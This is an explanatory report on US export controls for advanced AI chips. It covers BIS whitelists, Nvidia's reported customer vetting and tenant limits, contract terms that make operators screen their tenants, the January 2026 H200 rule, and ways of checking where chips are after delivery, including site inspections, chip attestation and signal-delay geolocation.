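No data center is publicly known to have received approved-customer status. BIS had expected only ten applications, and it had little time to approve any because it revised the program after three months and announced four months later that it would abandon the revision. Since that announcement, the government has relied on individual licenses and agreements with foreign governments.

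According to the law firm Pillsbury, the AI Diffusion Rule included changes to the data center program as well as controls on model weights. The rule created a "universal" status for companies from the United States and close allies, and a "national" status for companies building in a single country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives January 15, 2026 as the start date for approved companies' basic security obligations, but BIS never enforced the rule.

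When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it also amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the VEU program. If that amendment undid the 2025 changes, the October 2024 version of the program is back in force, and data centers in the five countries that came under the license requirement in November, such as Malaysia, could apply. An operator may want to confirm this with BIS before spending weeks on an application.

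Even a long-standing approval can end for reasons that have little to do with the company's conduct. In August 2025, BIS gave the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix 120 days' notice that their factories in China would lose VEU status. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the companies now have annual licenses instead, so their supply of chipmaking tools is uncertain from year to year.

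### Approved and authorized chip designers

BIS keeps another whitelist for companies that design chips and pay a factory to make them. The factory may not be able to tell from a design file how powerful the finished chip will be, and its contract may forbid it to look closely, so a dishonest designer can describe an AI chip as something weaker. In 2024, for example, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

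A January 2025 due diligence rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) requires a factory or packaging company to assume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless it can establish otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the requirement covers chips made with the "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one, so it includes many ordinary phone and car chips.

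The presumption is easiest to overcome when the chip comes from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. The factory may then rely on the designer's statement, such as a data sheet, that the chip's performance is below the control threshold. The status doesn't let anyone buy a restricted chip without a license.

"Approved" designers are on a list in the EAR, which has included Nvidia, AMD and Apple since the rule came out. To join it, a designer applies to BIS with details of its ownership and products and agrees to inspections. There is no list of "authorized" designers, because a company qualifies by meeting these conditions:

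1. Its headquarters are in Taiwan or one of the allied countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5.
2. It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters there.
3. It gives the factory information about its chips and customers, which the factory reports to BIS.
4. Since April 13, 2026, it must also have applied to become an approved designer.

Authorized status ends 180 days after the application. A designer that applied on April 14, 2026 and heard nothing from BIS would have lost the status on October 11, even though the delay wasn't its fault. The limit prevents companies from relying on a pending application indefinitely, but an honest designer would be better protected if BIS also had to decide by a deadline.

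A designer with neither status has had to rely on the factory, or a packaging company on a separate approved list, to certify that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most large AI chips use. A car chip with 20 billion transistors could pass even if BIS knew nothing about its designer.

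The November 2026 rule removes some of these alternatives for designers in places where AI chips need a license. Morrison Foerster notes that where the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered can matter as well as where the designer is located. BIS wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that use manufacturers in other countries to make their advanced chips. The change makes a place on the approved list more valuable to a designer in Singapore or Malaysia, since neither country is in the groups whose designers can be authorized. A small company with a harmless product may also have to wait for a BIS decision when a transistor count used to be enough.

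### Nvidia's list

On July 13, 2026, the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had created a whitelist of Asian customers. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) says that Nvidia had stepped up checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that more than half of its previous customers there no longer qualified. The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* adds that neoclouds were especially likely to fail the initial review. Excluded companies can reapply after making changes.

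Nvidia employees reportedly visit customers' data centers, verify their contracts and interview the end users. The interviews let Nvidia question companies other than its direct customers. If a neocloud says that a Japanese drug company will rent 500 chips, for example, Nvidia can ask the drug company what it plans to do with them. The interview would make deception harder to arrange, though it would not expose a tenant that was itself a front.

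Nvidia's choice of countries goes beyond the licensing rules. A Japanese customer can satisfy the EAR and still fail Nvidia's review. The November rule for Singapore and Malaysia was also four months away when the Financial Times published its report.

"More than half" is a share of customers, not of sales, so Nvidia may have lost little revenue if the excluded companies were mostly small. The figure also doesn't show how much smuggling the review stopped, because a company could fail for diverting chips or for being unable to produce a contract.

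### What Nvidia has confirmed

Almost everything known about the list comes from the three unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department immediately responded to its questions. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) describes the list as internal, and Nvidia has not published the names on it or the criteria for inclusion. The claim that Commerce provides "oversight and political backing" also comes from unnamed people.

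Nvidia's public statements are consistent with tighter vetting but don't establish that the whitelist exists. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* quotes Jensen Huang as saying, "We insist our partners are compliant." He said this in May 2026, after Taiwan had begun to act against chip smuggling but before the whitelist was reported. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery and would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use its location-reporting software. It also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board.

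Four days earlier, another Financial Times report had suggested how Nvidia can enforce a decision about customers it doesn't sell to directly. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. This account also relies on three unnamed sources. It is not known how long the halt will last or whether it covered companies on the whitelist. If it did, Nvidia's approval lost much of its value within a few months.

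### AMD and the server makers

There is no public evidence that AMD keeps a comparable whitelist. Its AI chips are subject to the same controls, so it has to screen its customers, but it could do this order by order. In *New rules of AI chip access*, Singal (2026) quotes the analyst Pareekh Jain, who expects AMD and Intel to strengthen their vetting and Nvidia's approach to become the industry standard. Stricter vetting would not necessarily involve a list, however.

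Server makers can refuse particular customers, as Supermicro's compliance staff did when they put Megaspeed on hold. No server maker is publicly known to keep its own list of approved customers, although Dell and Supermicro reportedly apply Nvidia's decisions to machines that contain Nvidia chips. A customer that Nvidia rejects might therefore ask the same server maker for AMD chips. The server maker should find out why Nvidia refused the customer before selling it a different chip.

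### Comparing the lists

The government and private lists differ most in how much an applicant can learn about the decision. The table uses the October 2024 terms for data centers, and its last column is based on the reports about Nvidia.

| | Data center VEUs | Approved chip designers | Nvidia's whitelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published names | Yes | Yes | No |
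| After a refusal | The company can still receive chips under ordinary licenses | The factory has to overcome the presumption another way or get a license | The company can reapply after making changes |
| Duration | No fixed end, but reports are due every six months | No fixed end known | Unknown |
| Removal | By majority vote of the committee | By a change to the published list | Apparently at Nvidia's discretion |

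BIS normally has to give reasons when it intends to deny an export license, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The section of the EAR on validated end users has no similar requirement and no appeal procedure of its own. But a data center that BIS leaves off the list can still apply for a license, and it would have those protections during that process.

Nvidia's customers have no such alternative. Even a license from BIS would not require Nvidia to sell to them. Companies can reapply "after making changes", which implies that Nvidia tells at least some of them what was wrong. It is unclear how specific the explanation is, or whether anyone other than the original reviewers considers the new application.

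One of Nvidia's requirements may have become public since July. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported limit on how much business Nvidia's cloud partners may do with Chinese companies. It is not known whether a customer must accept the limit to stay on the whitelist.

### The case for private lists

A chipmaker can act much faster than a government. Nvidia reportedly reviewed its customers in three countries within a few months, while the government's data center program has produced no known approval in more than two years. Nvidia can also revise the questions it asks customers when smugglers change methods, without writing a regulation or negotiating with a foreign ministry.

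Nvidia also knows the market better than BIS or any single server maker. Suppose a neocloud orders 300 servers from Dell and another 300 from Supermicro for the same hall, which has power for only 300. Each seller sees an order that fits the site. Nvidia supplies chips to both, so if it asks them to name the final customer, it can see that the hall can't power both orders. Its engineers also know what a working installation looks like, so they will notice if a supposed operator can't explain how it plans to cool the machines.

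The law also allows a vendor to be stricter than BIS. BIS needs a legal basis to stop a sale to a Japanese company, but Nvidia can generally decline the sale because it finds the company's answers unconvincing. This is useful when the evidence would worry a careful seller but is too weak to justify adding the company to the Entity List.

### The case against them

Secrecy makes it impossible for outsiders to tell whether Nvidia's list works. Imagine two groups of 100 customers, in which the review excludes 54 each time:

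| | Mostly honest customers | Mostly dishonest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers diverting chips | 10 | 55 |
| Diverters excluded | 9 | 50 |
| Honest customers excluded | 45 | 4 |
| Total excluded | 54 | 54 |

Both results match the report that more than half of the customers failed. In the first group, five out of six exclusions are mistakes. In the second, the review is accurate, and Nvidia should have done it years ago. Nvidia could help outsiders judge the review by publishing how many companies failed for each general reason and how many later returned to the list, without naming them.

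A mistake can be very costly for a neocloud, which can no longer buy the chips it rents out. Customers that need computing power immediately will go to a competitor, and lenders may withdraw. Even if the neocloud reapplies successfully after six months, it may have lost the contracts that justified the order.

Large buyers can also satisfy the reviewers more easily because they have lawyers, long-standing contracts and audited accounts, while a startup may still be signing up its first tenants. Devroop Dhar, head of the consultancy Primus Partners, told Singal that extra paperwork and ownership declarations could delay smaller AI companies with tight budgets and schedules. Analysts in the same article expect longer purchasing times for Indian cloud companies, though India is not a focus of the reported checks. A neocloud may also need tenants to qualify for the chips it needs to attract them.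 Nvidia could solve this by approving a small first delivery and allowing more once real users arrive.

Nvidia also has a financial stake in the market it polices. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank that supports cloud companies and demand for its chips. Refusing to approve a neocloud it backs could hurt Nvidia's own investment, while refusing one of that neocloud's competitors could help it. Nobody has shown that this conflict of interest has influenced the whitelist, but a committee of government departments would not have it.

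If Commerce helps run the list, an excluded company can also complain that the government may be influencing a refusal without giving it the reasons or the 20 days to respond that it would be owed in a licensing case. Nvidia would be free to refuse a customer on its own, but Commerce should not be able to avoid its own procedures by working through a private company.

The advantages are strong enough to justify private lists for large orders of advanced chips, but not their present secrecy. Nvidia could publish its main requirements and tell rejected companies which one they failed, while keeping its sources confidential. It might object that this would teach smugglers how to pass, but BIS already publishes its red flags and the evidence it wants from data centers, and a company without a data center would find it hard to pass a site visit. The new chief compliance officer could hear appeals,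 provided the people who sell to neoclouds or manage Nvidia's investments in them have no part in the decision.

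## Making buyers screen their own customers

Even a thorough review before a sale covers only the tenants a data center operator has at the time, and the operator may sign up new ones every week. Chipmakers and server makers have no contract with these tenants and can't see their accounts, so they make the operator screen them as a condition of the sale.

Counting the hardware at the delivery address can't replace this screening. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An operator that did this would not have to smuggle anything, because the chips could stay in the declared building while customers in another country used them.

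This arrangement is weak because operators earn rent from the tenants they are supposed to turn away. AI servers lose value whether or not anyone uses them, so an operator with empty racks has a strong reason to believe a suspicious tenant's claims. The sales contract therefore has to penalize careless screening and give the seller a way to check the operator's screening.

### What the contract has to cover

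Suppose an American server maker sells 1,000 H100s to an operator in Norway. The operator would cross the November rule's threshold if it rented 758 of them to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

The seller can start with a warranty, a statement of facts that the seller relies on. The operator might state that its ultimate parent is Norwegian and that its Chinese tenants rent no more than 100 H100s. If either statement is false, the seller can normally claim damages or cancel the contract. But a warranty only covers the situation on the day it is given, so it would not be breached if a company in Shenzhen bought one of the tenants a month later. The operator therefore also has to promise to keep the number of chips rented by Chinese tenants below an agreed ceiling and to report changes in its tenants' ownership. A ceiling of 600 chips would be safer than 757 because it would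 leave time to deal with a sudden change.

The seller usually can't enforce these promises against a tenant, since the two have no contract. But the seller can require the operator to put the same terms in every rental agreement, and to make any tenant that sublets do the same. If one tenant is a reseller with 40 small customers, the operator needs to know each customer's name and where it is headquartered. Otherwise the operator has to rely on the reseller's word that none of them is Chinese.

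A ban on resale stops the operator from passing the servers to a company the seller has not screened. It should cover leases of whole machines as well as sales, or the operator could hand over control of a machine while remaining its legal owner. A complete ban would hurt an operator that goes bankrupt or wants to replace old chips, so the contract can allow a resale once the seller has screened the new buyer.

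When a buyer resells chips, its end-use statement does not help identify the new buyer. The November rule has made this problem more urgent. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centers that serve Chinese companies.

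Audit rights let the seller check whether the operator's records match the operator's promises. The most useful records show where each tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered and how many chips the tenant uses. Operators have good reason to keep their customer lists from a supplier that also deals with their competitors. An independent auditor could examine the list and tell the seller only how many chips are used in total by tenants whose ultimate parents are headquartered in restricted countries, and whether any tenant is on the Entity List.

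A seller that obtains audit rights also has to use them. If it could have asked for a buyer's tenant list but never did, it would have trouble explaining why it didn't know who the tenants were.

If the operator breaks its promises, the seller can cancel undelivered orders and stop supplying spare parts, repairs and software, but it generally can't take back servers the operator has paid for. The seller's main leverage is future supply, so termination is a much weaker threat to an operator that already has enough chips than to one that wants to expand.

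None of these terms transfers the seller's legal responsibility to the buyer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) recommends contractual certifications but warns that they don't outweigh red flags that they are false. It also suggests asking for new certifications periodically and, before the sale, checking the operator's technical safeguards, such as identity checks on users and blocks on logins from certain countries.

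### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The most detailed official version of these duties is a BIS rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). It took effect on January 15, 2026. Several of its conditions for case-by-case review depend on information that only the buyer has.

| Subject | What the buyer has to provide | What the exporter does with it |
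|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | A description of its KYC procedures | Submits the description to BIS |
| Remote users | The names of intended users tied to eight places | Gives BIS the list |
| Rented computing | Commitments about users and the models they train | Verifies the commitments |
| Physical security | Details of how it protects the site | Describes them in the application |

The KYC procedures have to keep out parties on the Entity List, military and military-intelligence users, and anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. In its explanation, BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the regulation requires only a description of them and sets no minimum standard. By contrast, the 2024 proposal for cloud companies specified the information they would have to collect, including customers' internet addresses. An exporter under the January rule has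 to guess how much screening will satisfy BIS.

The list of remote users covers people and companies in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies elsewhere if they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in one of these places. Myanmar is in Country Group D:5 but is not one of the eight. Being on the list doesn't bar a company from using the chips. An ordinary Chinese retailer can rent them if BIS knows about it beforehand and approves the application.

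For a cloud company in Shanghai, the list would include nearly every tenant. The company may be unwilling to give a foreign government that much information, and Chinese data law may restrict what it can share. The rule also requires only "intended" users to be listed, so it is unclear what happens when a new tenant signs up after BIS issues the license. The periodic certifications that Morgan Lewis recommends, or a license condition requiring the exporter to update the list, would partly solve this problem.

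BIS also wants the application to stipulate that the receiving site will "manage and limit" the computing it rents out, for both training and running AI models. BIS doesn't set a maximum number of chips or hours. The limit is meant to prevent unauthorized access, so it restricts who may rent the chips, and a permitted tenant could apparently rent all of them.

### Controls on the finished models

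The January rule covers models trained on the chips as well as the chips' users. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter has to verify that neither the buyer nor its tenants will transfer the weights of such a model to an end user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. The buyer and its tenants also can't give a prohibited party remote access, directly or indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

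Read literally, the first commitment would stop a tenant from publishing its model's weights without BIS's permission, because anyone could then download them. This would be a serious restriction in China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading developers publish weights. The second could affect a developer that keeps its weights private but offers the model as a public chatbot. An employee of a military laboratory could open an account, so the developer would need to screen its own users. The duty to screen would then have passed from the exporter to the cloud company, and from the cloud company to the developer.

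An American exporter can't observe most of this. It can ask the cloud company for sample contracts and test whether the sign-up process rejects a listed company's name. It is much less likely to learn whether a tenant copied a model's weights to an undisclosed partner. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but its access to a data center in China depends on Beijing's cooperation.

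Morgan Lewis called the conditions on remote users a significant departure from BIS's old position that cloud access alone is not an export. In January, ten months before the remote access rule appeared, the firm suggested that BIS might be reconsidering that position.

### Performance, volume and testing

Only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule can get case-by-case review. A chip must also have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit matters because memory speed often limits how fast large models run, so a chip with modest computing speed can still run them well if its memory is fast.

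The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's GB200 exceeds both the TPP and memory-speed limits.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes refusal if the same chips would ship from a third country or, under this rule, if they are going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A Chinese cloud company might therefore get H200s more easily for Shanghai than for a data center abroad, where American officials would probably find it easier to inspect them.

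The volume cap is 50% of what US customers have received. BIS's explanation applies the cap to shipments and the regulation applies it to total processing performance (TPP), but the result is the same for a single chip model. If US customers have received 900,000 H200s since the chip's launch, exporters can send up to 450,000 to China and Macau. China can therefore get at most a third of the two markets' combined supply. The cap will stop rising when US customers switch from the H200 to newer chips.

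The applicant also has to show that the exports won't delay any American orders for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from those orders. A server maker would probably need Nvidia's help to prove this, as it would for the volume cap figures.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. It may test a sample, but it chooses the sample itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and must have no financial stake in the transaction. BIS can disqualify it at any time, for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to the case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. The test can catch an exporter that ships more powerful chips than it declared, but it does not screen the customer.

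The testing requirement also exposes chips bound for China to a tariff. According to Morgan Lewis, the White House announced a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range on January 14, and linked it to an earlier plan to allow H200 exports in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so it has to enter the United States before it can qualify for export to China. It would then normally incur the tariff, because the exemptions are mostly for chips that stay in the country.

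### What BIS has licensed and what has shipped

So far, the Chinese government appears to have been a bigger obstacle to these sales than the screening conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* summarizes a Financial Times report that Chinese customs officials had blocked the newly approved chips from entering the country and that parts suppliers had paused production. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify their account. Around July 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that Beijing was still refusing to let Chinese companies buy the H200.

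Nvidia had reportedly expected orders from China for more than a million chips. To fill them under the volume cap, it would first have had to ship at least two million H200s to users in the United States.

BIS expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year. It doesn't normally publish its decisions on individual applications, and there is no reliable public count of the licenses it has granted under the rule or the chips that have shipped. Outsiders therefore can't tell what BIS accepts as "rigorous" screening, or whether a Chinese cloud company has ever handed over its list of tenants.

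### Nvidia's 51% demand

On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had told cloud companies to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. Stan writes that the demand applies only to new contracts. Nvidia had not previously imposed such a limit. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked about it, and argued that America's AI infrastructure has to win worldwide.

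Nvidia reportedly made the demand only verbally, through its sales force and regional teams. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators with Chinese customers now have to track those customers' share. Without a written definition, they can't be sure how to calculate it, because the result could depend on whether Nvidia counts a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese and whether it measures the share over a month or a year.

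Even the unit of Nvidia's limit is uncertain. Stan's account of the Financial Times report refers to a share of "services", while *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to revenue. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Limits on revenue and on chips can produce different results, and neither matches the November rule, which limits the total computing power a data center supplies.

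The table compares three hypothetical operators. Each keeps its chips in one data center and rents them all out. The two neoclouds have no other income and charge every tenant the same price. None of the Chinese tenants qualifies for the recommender-system exemption.

| Operator | GB200 chips | Rented to Chinese-owned companies | Revenue from those companies | TPP supplied to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
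| Large neocloud | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 40,000,000 |
| Small neocloud | 200 | 150 | 75% | 6,000,000 |
| Telephone company | 1,000 | 600 | 3% | 24,000,000 |

The large neocloud easily passes Nvidia's test, since only 10% of its revenue comes from Chinese companies. But it supplies them with more than three times the 12,000,000 TPP allowed without a license. The small neocloud fails Nvidia's test, though it supplies only half of that threshold. The telephone company supplies twice the threshold. It passes Nvidia's test if Nvidia measures revenue, because most of its revenue comes from phone bills, but fails if Nvidia counts chips.

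For a neocloud with a single data center, the two limits are equal at about 612 GB200 chips, because 49% of 612 is 300, the most it can rent to Chinese companies without a license. Nvidia's limit is stricter for smaller data centers, and the law is stricter for larger ones. If the large neocloud divided its 1,000 Chinese-rented chips equally among four unconnected data centers, each would supply 10,000,000 TPP and stay below the legal threshold, but the revenue share would not change.

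Revenue is also easier to manipulate than a count of chips. A neocloud that rented 60% of its chips to Chinese companies at half price would get only 43% of its revenue from them. It could collect the other half of the price through a related company.

A percentage can still help measure how much an operator depends on Chinese tenants. An operator that gets most of its income from them has the most to lose by turning one away, so a seller has less reason to trust its screening. Nvidia made its demand about two weeks before the November rule took effect, while renting to Chinese companies still generally didn't require a license. Operators that treat 51% as the legal test could now break the law by mistake.

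### Nvidia's warning and the sellers' ban

CNBC reported on November 17 that Nvidia had warned customers about the legal risks of serving Chinese companies remotely. Other publications disagree about which measure Nvidia meant. According to Lenta.ru's *Лишившийся гендиректора техногигант предупредил клиентов о связанных с Китаем рисках* (2026), a Russian summary of the CNBC story, the warning concerned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill still before the Senate. Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026) connects it to the Commerce Department rule that was about to take effect.

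For an operator that already has Chinese tenants, the bill could bring penalties for the rental itself, while the rule mainly puts its future supply of chips at risk. Lenta.ru reports that Nvidia spoke of legal action by US authorities against itself and its customers. That description matches the bill somewhat better than the rule, although an operator can also break the present rules by transferring chips to a new use without a license.

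On November 26, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that some companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply them if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies. Stan notes that this is stricter than Nvidia's own limit. It is also stricter than the November rule, which allows rentals to Chinese companies below the threshold.

A complete ban appeals to sellers because it is simple. The seller can ask whether the operator has any Chinese tenants, and doesn't have to add up TPP, trace network links between sites or decide what counts as a recommender system. But an operator that admits to one small Chinese tenant loses its supply of chips, which gives it a reason to leave that tenant off the list.

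## Checking where chips are after delivery

An operator that hides a tenant from its supplier could also hide the sale of its servers. To check whether chips are still where the customer said they would be, BIS or the seller must either send someone to look or collect evidence of the chips' location from the machines.

### Who inspects the site

BIS carries out "end-use checks" abroad, some before it decides on a license application and some, called post-shipment verifications, after the goods arrive. Most of the inspectors are export control officers stationed at about a dozen American embassies and consulates. Agents based in the United States make extra trips. The inspectors have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent and the customer's cooperation. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges and joins the visits.

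Under an October 2022 policy, BIS may put a company on its Unverified List if a foreign government prevents a check on it for 60 days. Sellers then need a signed statement from the company even for goods that require no license. After another 60 days without a check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List.

Vendors send their own staff or hire auditors to inspect the chips, and the sales contract gives them the right to enter the customer's site. Nvidia also conducts post-shipment verifications, though its announcement of November 30, 2026 didn't include how many it conducts or how. Many operators buy their servers from another company, so Nvidia may have no contract with them. Operators who want more chips still have a reason to let Nvidia's inspectors in.

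### Matching serial numbers

A server maker can record the serial number of every server it ships and of the chip modules inside. The inspector should get this list from the seller, not the operator, and compare it with the labels on the installed machines. If 20 of 400 servers have numbers that aren't on the list, they may be warranty replacements, which the repair records should show. They could also come from another customer's order, and the seller would then want to know how the operator got them.

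A label is weak evidence by itself because anyone can move it to another machine. In the Supermicro case, the conspirators allegedly kept non-working replicas ready for inspectors. A careful inspector therefore asks the operator to switch on some servers and display the serial numbers stored in their chips. Nvidia's standard management software can read these numbers. A replica without working chips would fail this test, unless someone had altered the software to display false numbers.

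Servers still in their boxes are harder to check. The inspector can open a few boxes but has to come back after installation to see the machines running.

### Choosing a sample

Checking every machine at a large site takes a long time. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers in its summary of US smuggling cases. If each check took two minutes, one person would need about 70 hours.

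Inspectors can detect a large diversion by checking a small random sample of servers, but they need a much larger sample to detect a small one. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 50 of its 500 servers. An inspector who picks 28 serial numbers at random from the original seller's list and asks to see those machines has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has sold only five servers, the inspector needs to pick 225 for the same chance.

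The calculation assumes that the operator can't influence which machines are sampled. If the operator leads the inspector to a row it has chosen, the sample shows only that the row exists. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear monitoring, because the operator could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. An operator with two weeks' warning could also borrow servers from another site. Inspectors could keep it from showing the same machines twice by visiting its sites on the same day.

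BIS can't always surprise a customer when the host government has to agree to the visit, but a vendor can if its contract allows inspections at a day's notice.

### How many inspections are possible

BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023 on every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries that came under the new license requirement in November 2026 are in that region. At three checks a week, one officer would complete about 150 a year, and only some would involve AI servers.

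Vendors can expand inspections more easily because they can hire auditors and include the cost in their prices. A two-person team that visited two sites a week could cover about 100 a year, so ten teams could visit 250 data centers every quarter. Even quarterly visits would leave an operator three months to ship its servers elsewhere, whereas software can check chips' locations much more often.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

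Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for data center chips. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional tool for finding overheating, faulty or idle equipment. It consists of a small program, called an agent, on the customer's servers and a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

The agent gathers telemetry, the operating data that machines report automatically. This includes how hard the chips are working, their temperature, power use and errors, the condition of the network links between them, and the versions of their drivers and other software. Nvidia says the agent cannot change the server's settings and collects only data about the machine and its state. The code is public, and an operator can save a sample of the output to see what the agent sends.

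The data then goes to Nvidia's service, where the operator can view it on a dashboard. A newly enrolled machine normally appears within five minutes. The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, though the customer can change the period.

The service also groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. The operator assigns each machine to a zone, so a server's placement in the "Malaysia" zone doesn't verify that it is in Malaysia. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list separate fields for a machine's location and its zone's location, so the service may also store a location from another source.

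### How a report identifies a particular chip

A dishonest operator could change the public code and send invented temperatures or serial numbers. To make this harder, Fleet Intelligence uses attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of what it is and what software controls it.

Each chip that supports attestation contains its own private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. Nvidia also issues a certificate that lets others recognize signatures made with that key. The check works as follows:

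1. The agent requests evidence from the chip and supplies a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. The chip measures its firmware, the basic software that controls it, and signs the result together with the nonce.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia expects.
5. Fleet Intelligence records a pass or a fail.

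The nonce prevents an operator from recording a chip's response, selling the chip, and resending the same response in later checks. Nvidia runs these checks daily or whenever the customer asks. A pass means a genuine chip with approved firmware signed the evidence. To link that chip to a sale, Nvidia also needs a record of which certificate belongs to which delivered server.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell (which includes the GB200) and Vera Rubin. It can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100 and H200, but doesn't verify their identity through attestation. This is a serious gap because Hopper chips are still valuable and the January 2026 rule on exports to China was written largely for the H200.

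### The November 30 requirement

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a narrower requirement, with cloud providers in the region reportedly having to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

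The announcement gave no start date, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. The announcement also didn't specify whether the requirement covers chips that neoclouds already own.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is a small share of the millions the company has sold. Most operators presumably joined for the maintenance data, so the figure is evidence that the software works at a large scale, but not that it catches smugglers.

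Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

A smuggler can leave the agent off, so the seller also has to check which chips aren't reporting. If an operator has bought 1,000 chips and 940 are reporting, the seller can ask where the other 60 are. Some may be in boxes or under repair, and the seller can send an inspector to look for the rest. This makes better use of an inspector's time than checking a random sample, as long as someone compares the sales records with the reports and follows up on the differences.

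### Measuring location by signal delay

Attestation can identify a chip but not locate it, because a chip can sign evidence in Shenzhen as well as in Singapore. A network address is poor proof of location because a customer can route traffic through another country. Signal delay is harder to fake. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

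maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every piece of network equipment adds some delay. The table applies the formula to a chip that an operator claims to keep in Singapore.

| Round trip to a server in Singapore | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away? |
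|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes, but it could also be in Singapore |

An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its responses, but can't make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast response is therefore good evidence that a chip is not in China. A slow response may only mean that the network is busy, so repeating the test and using the fastest response makes the result more reliable.

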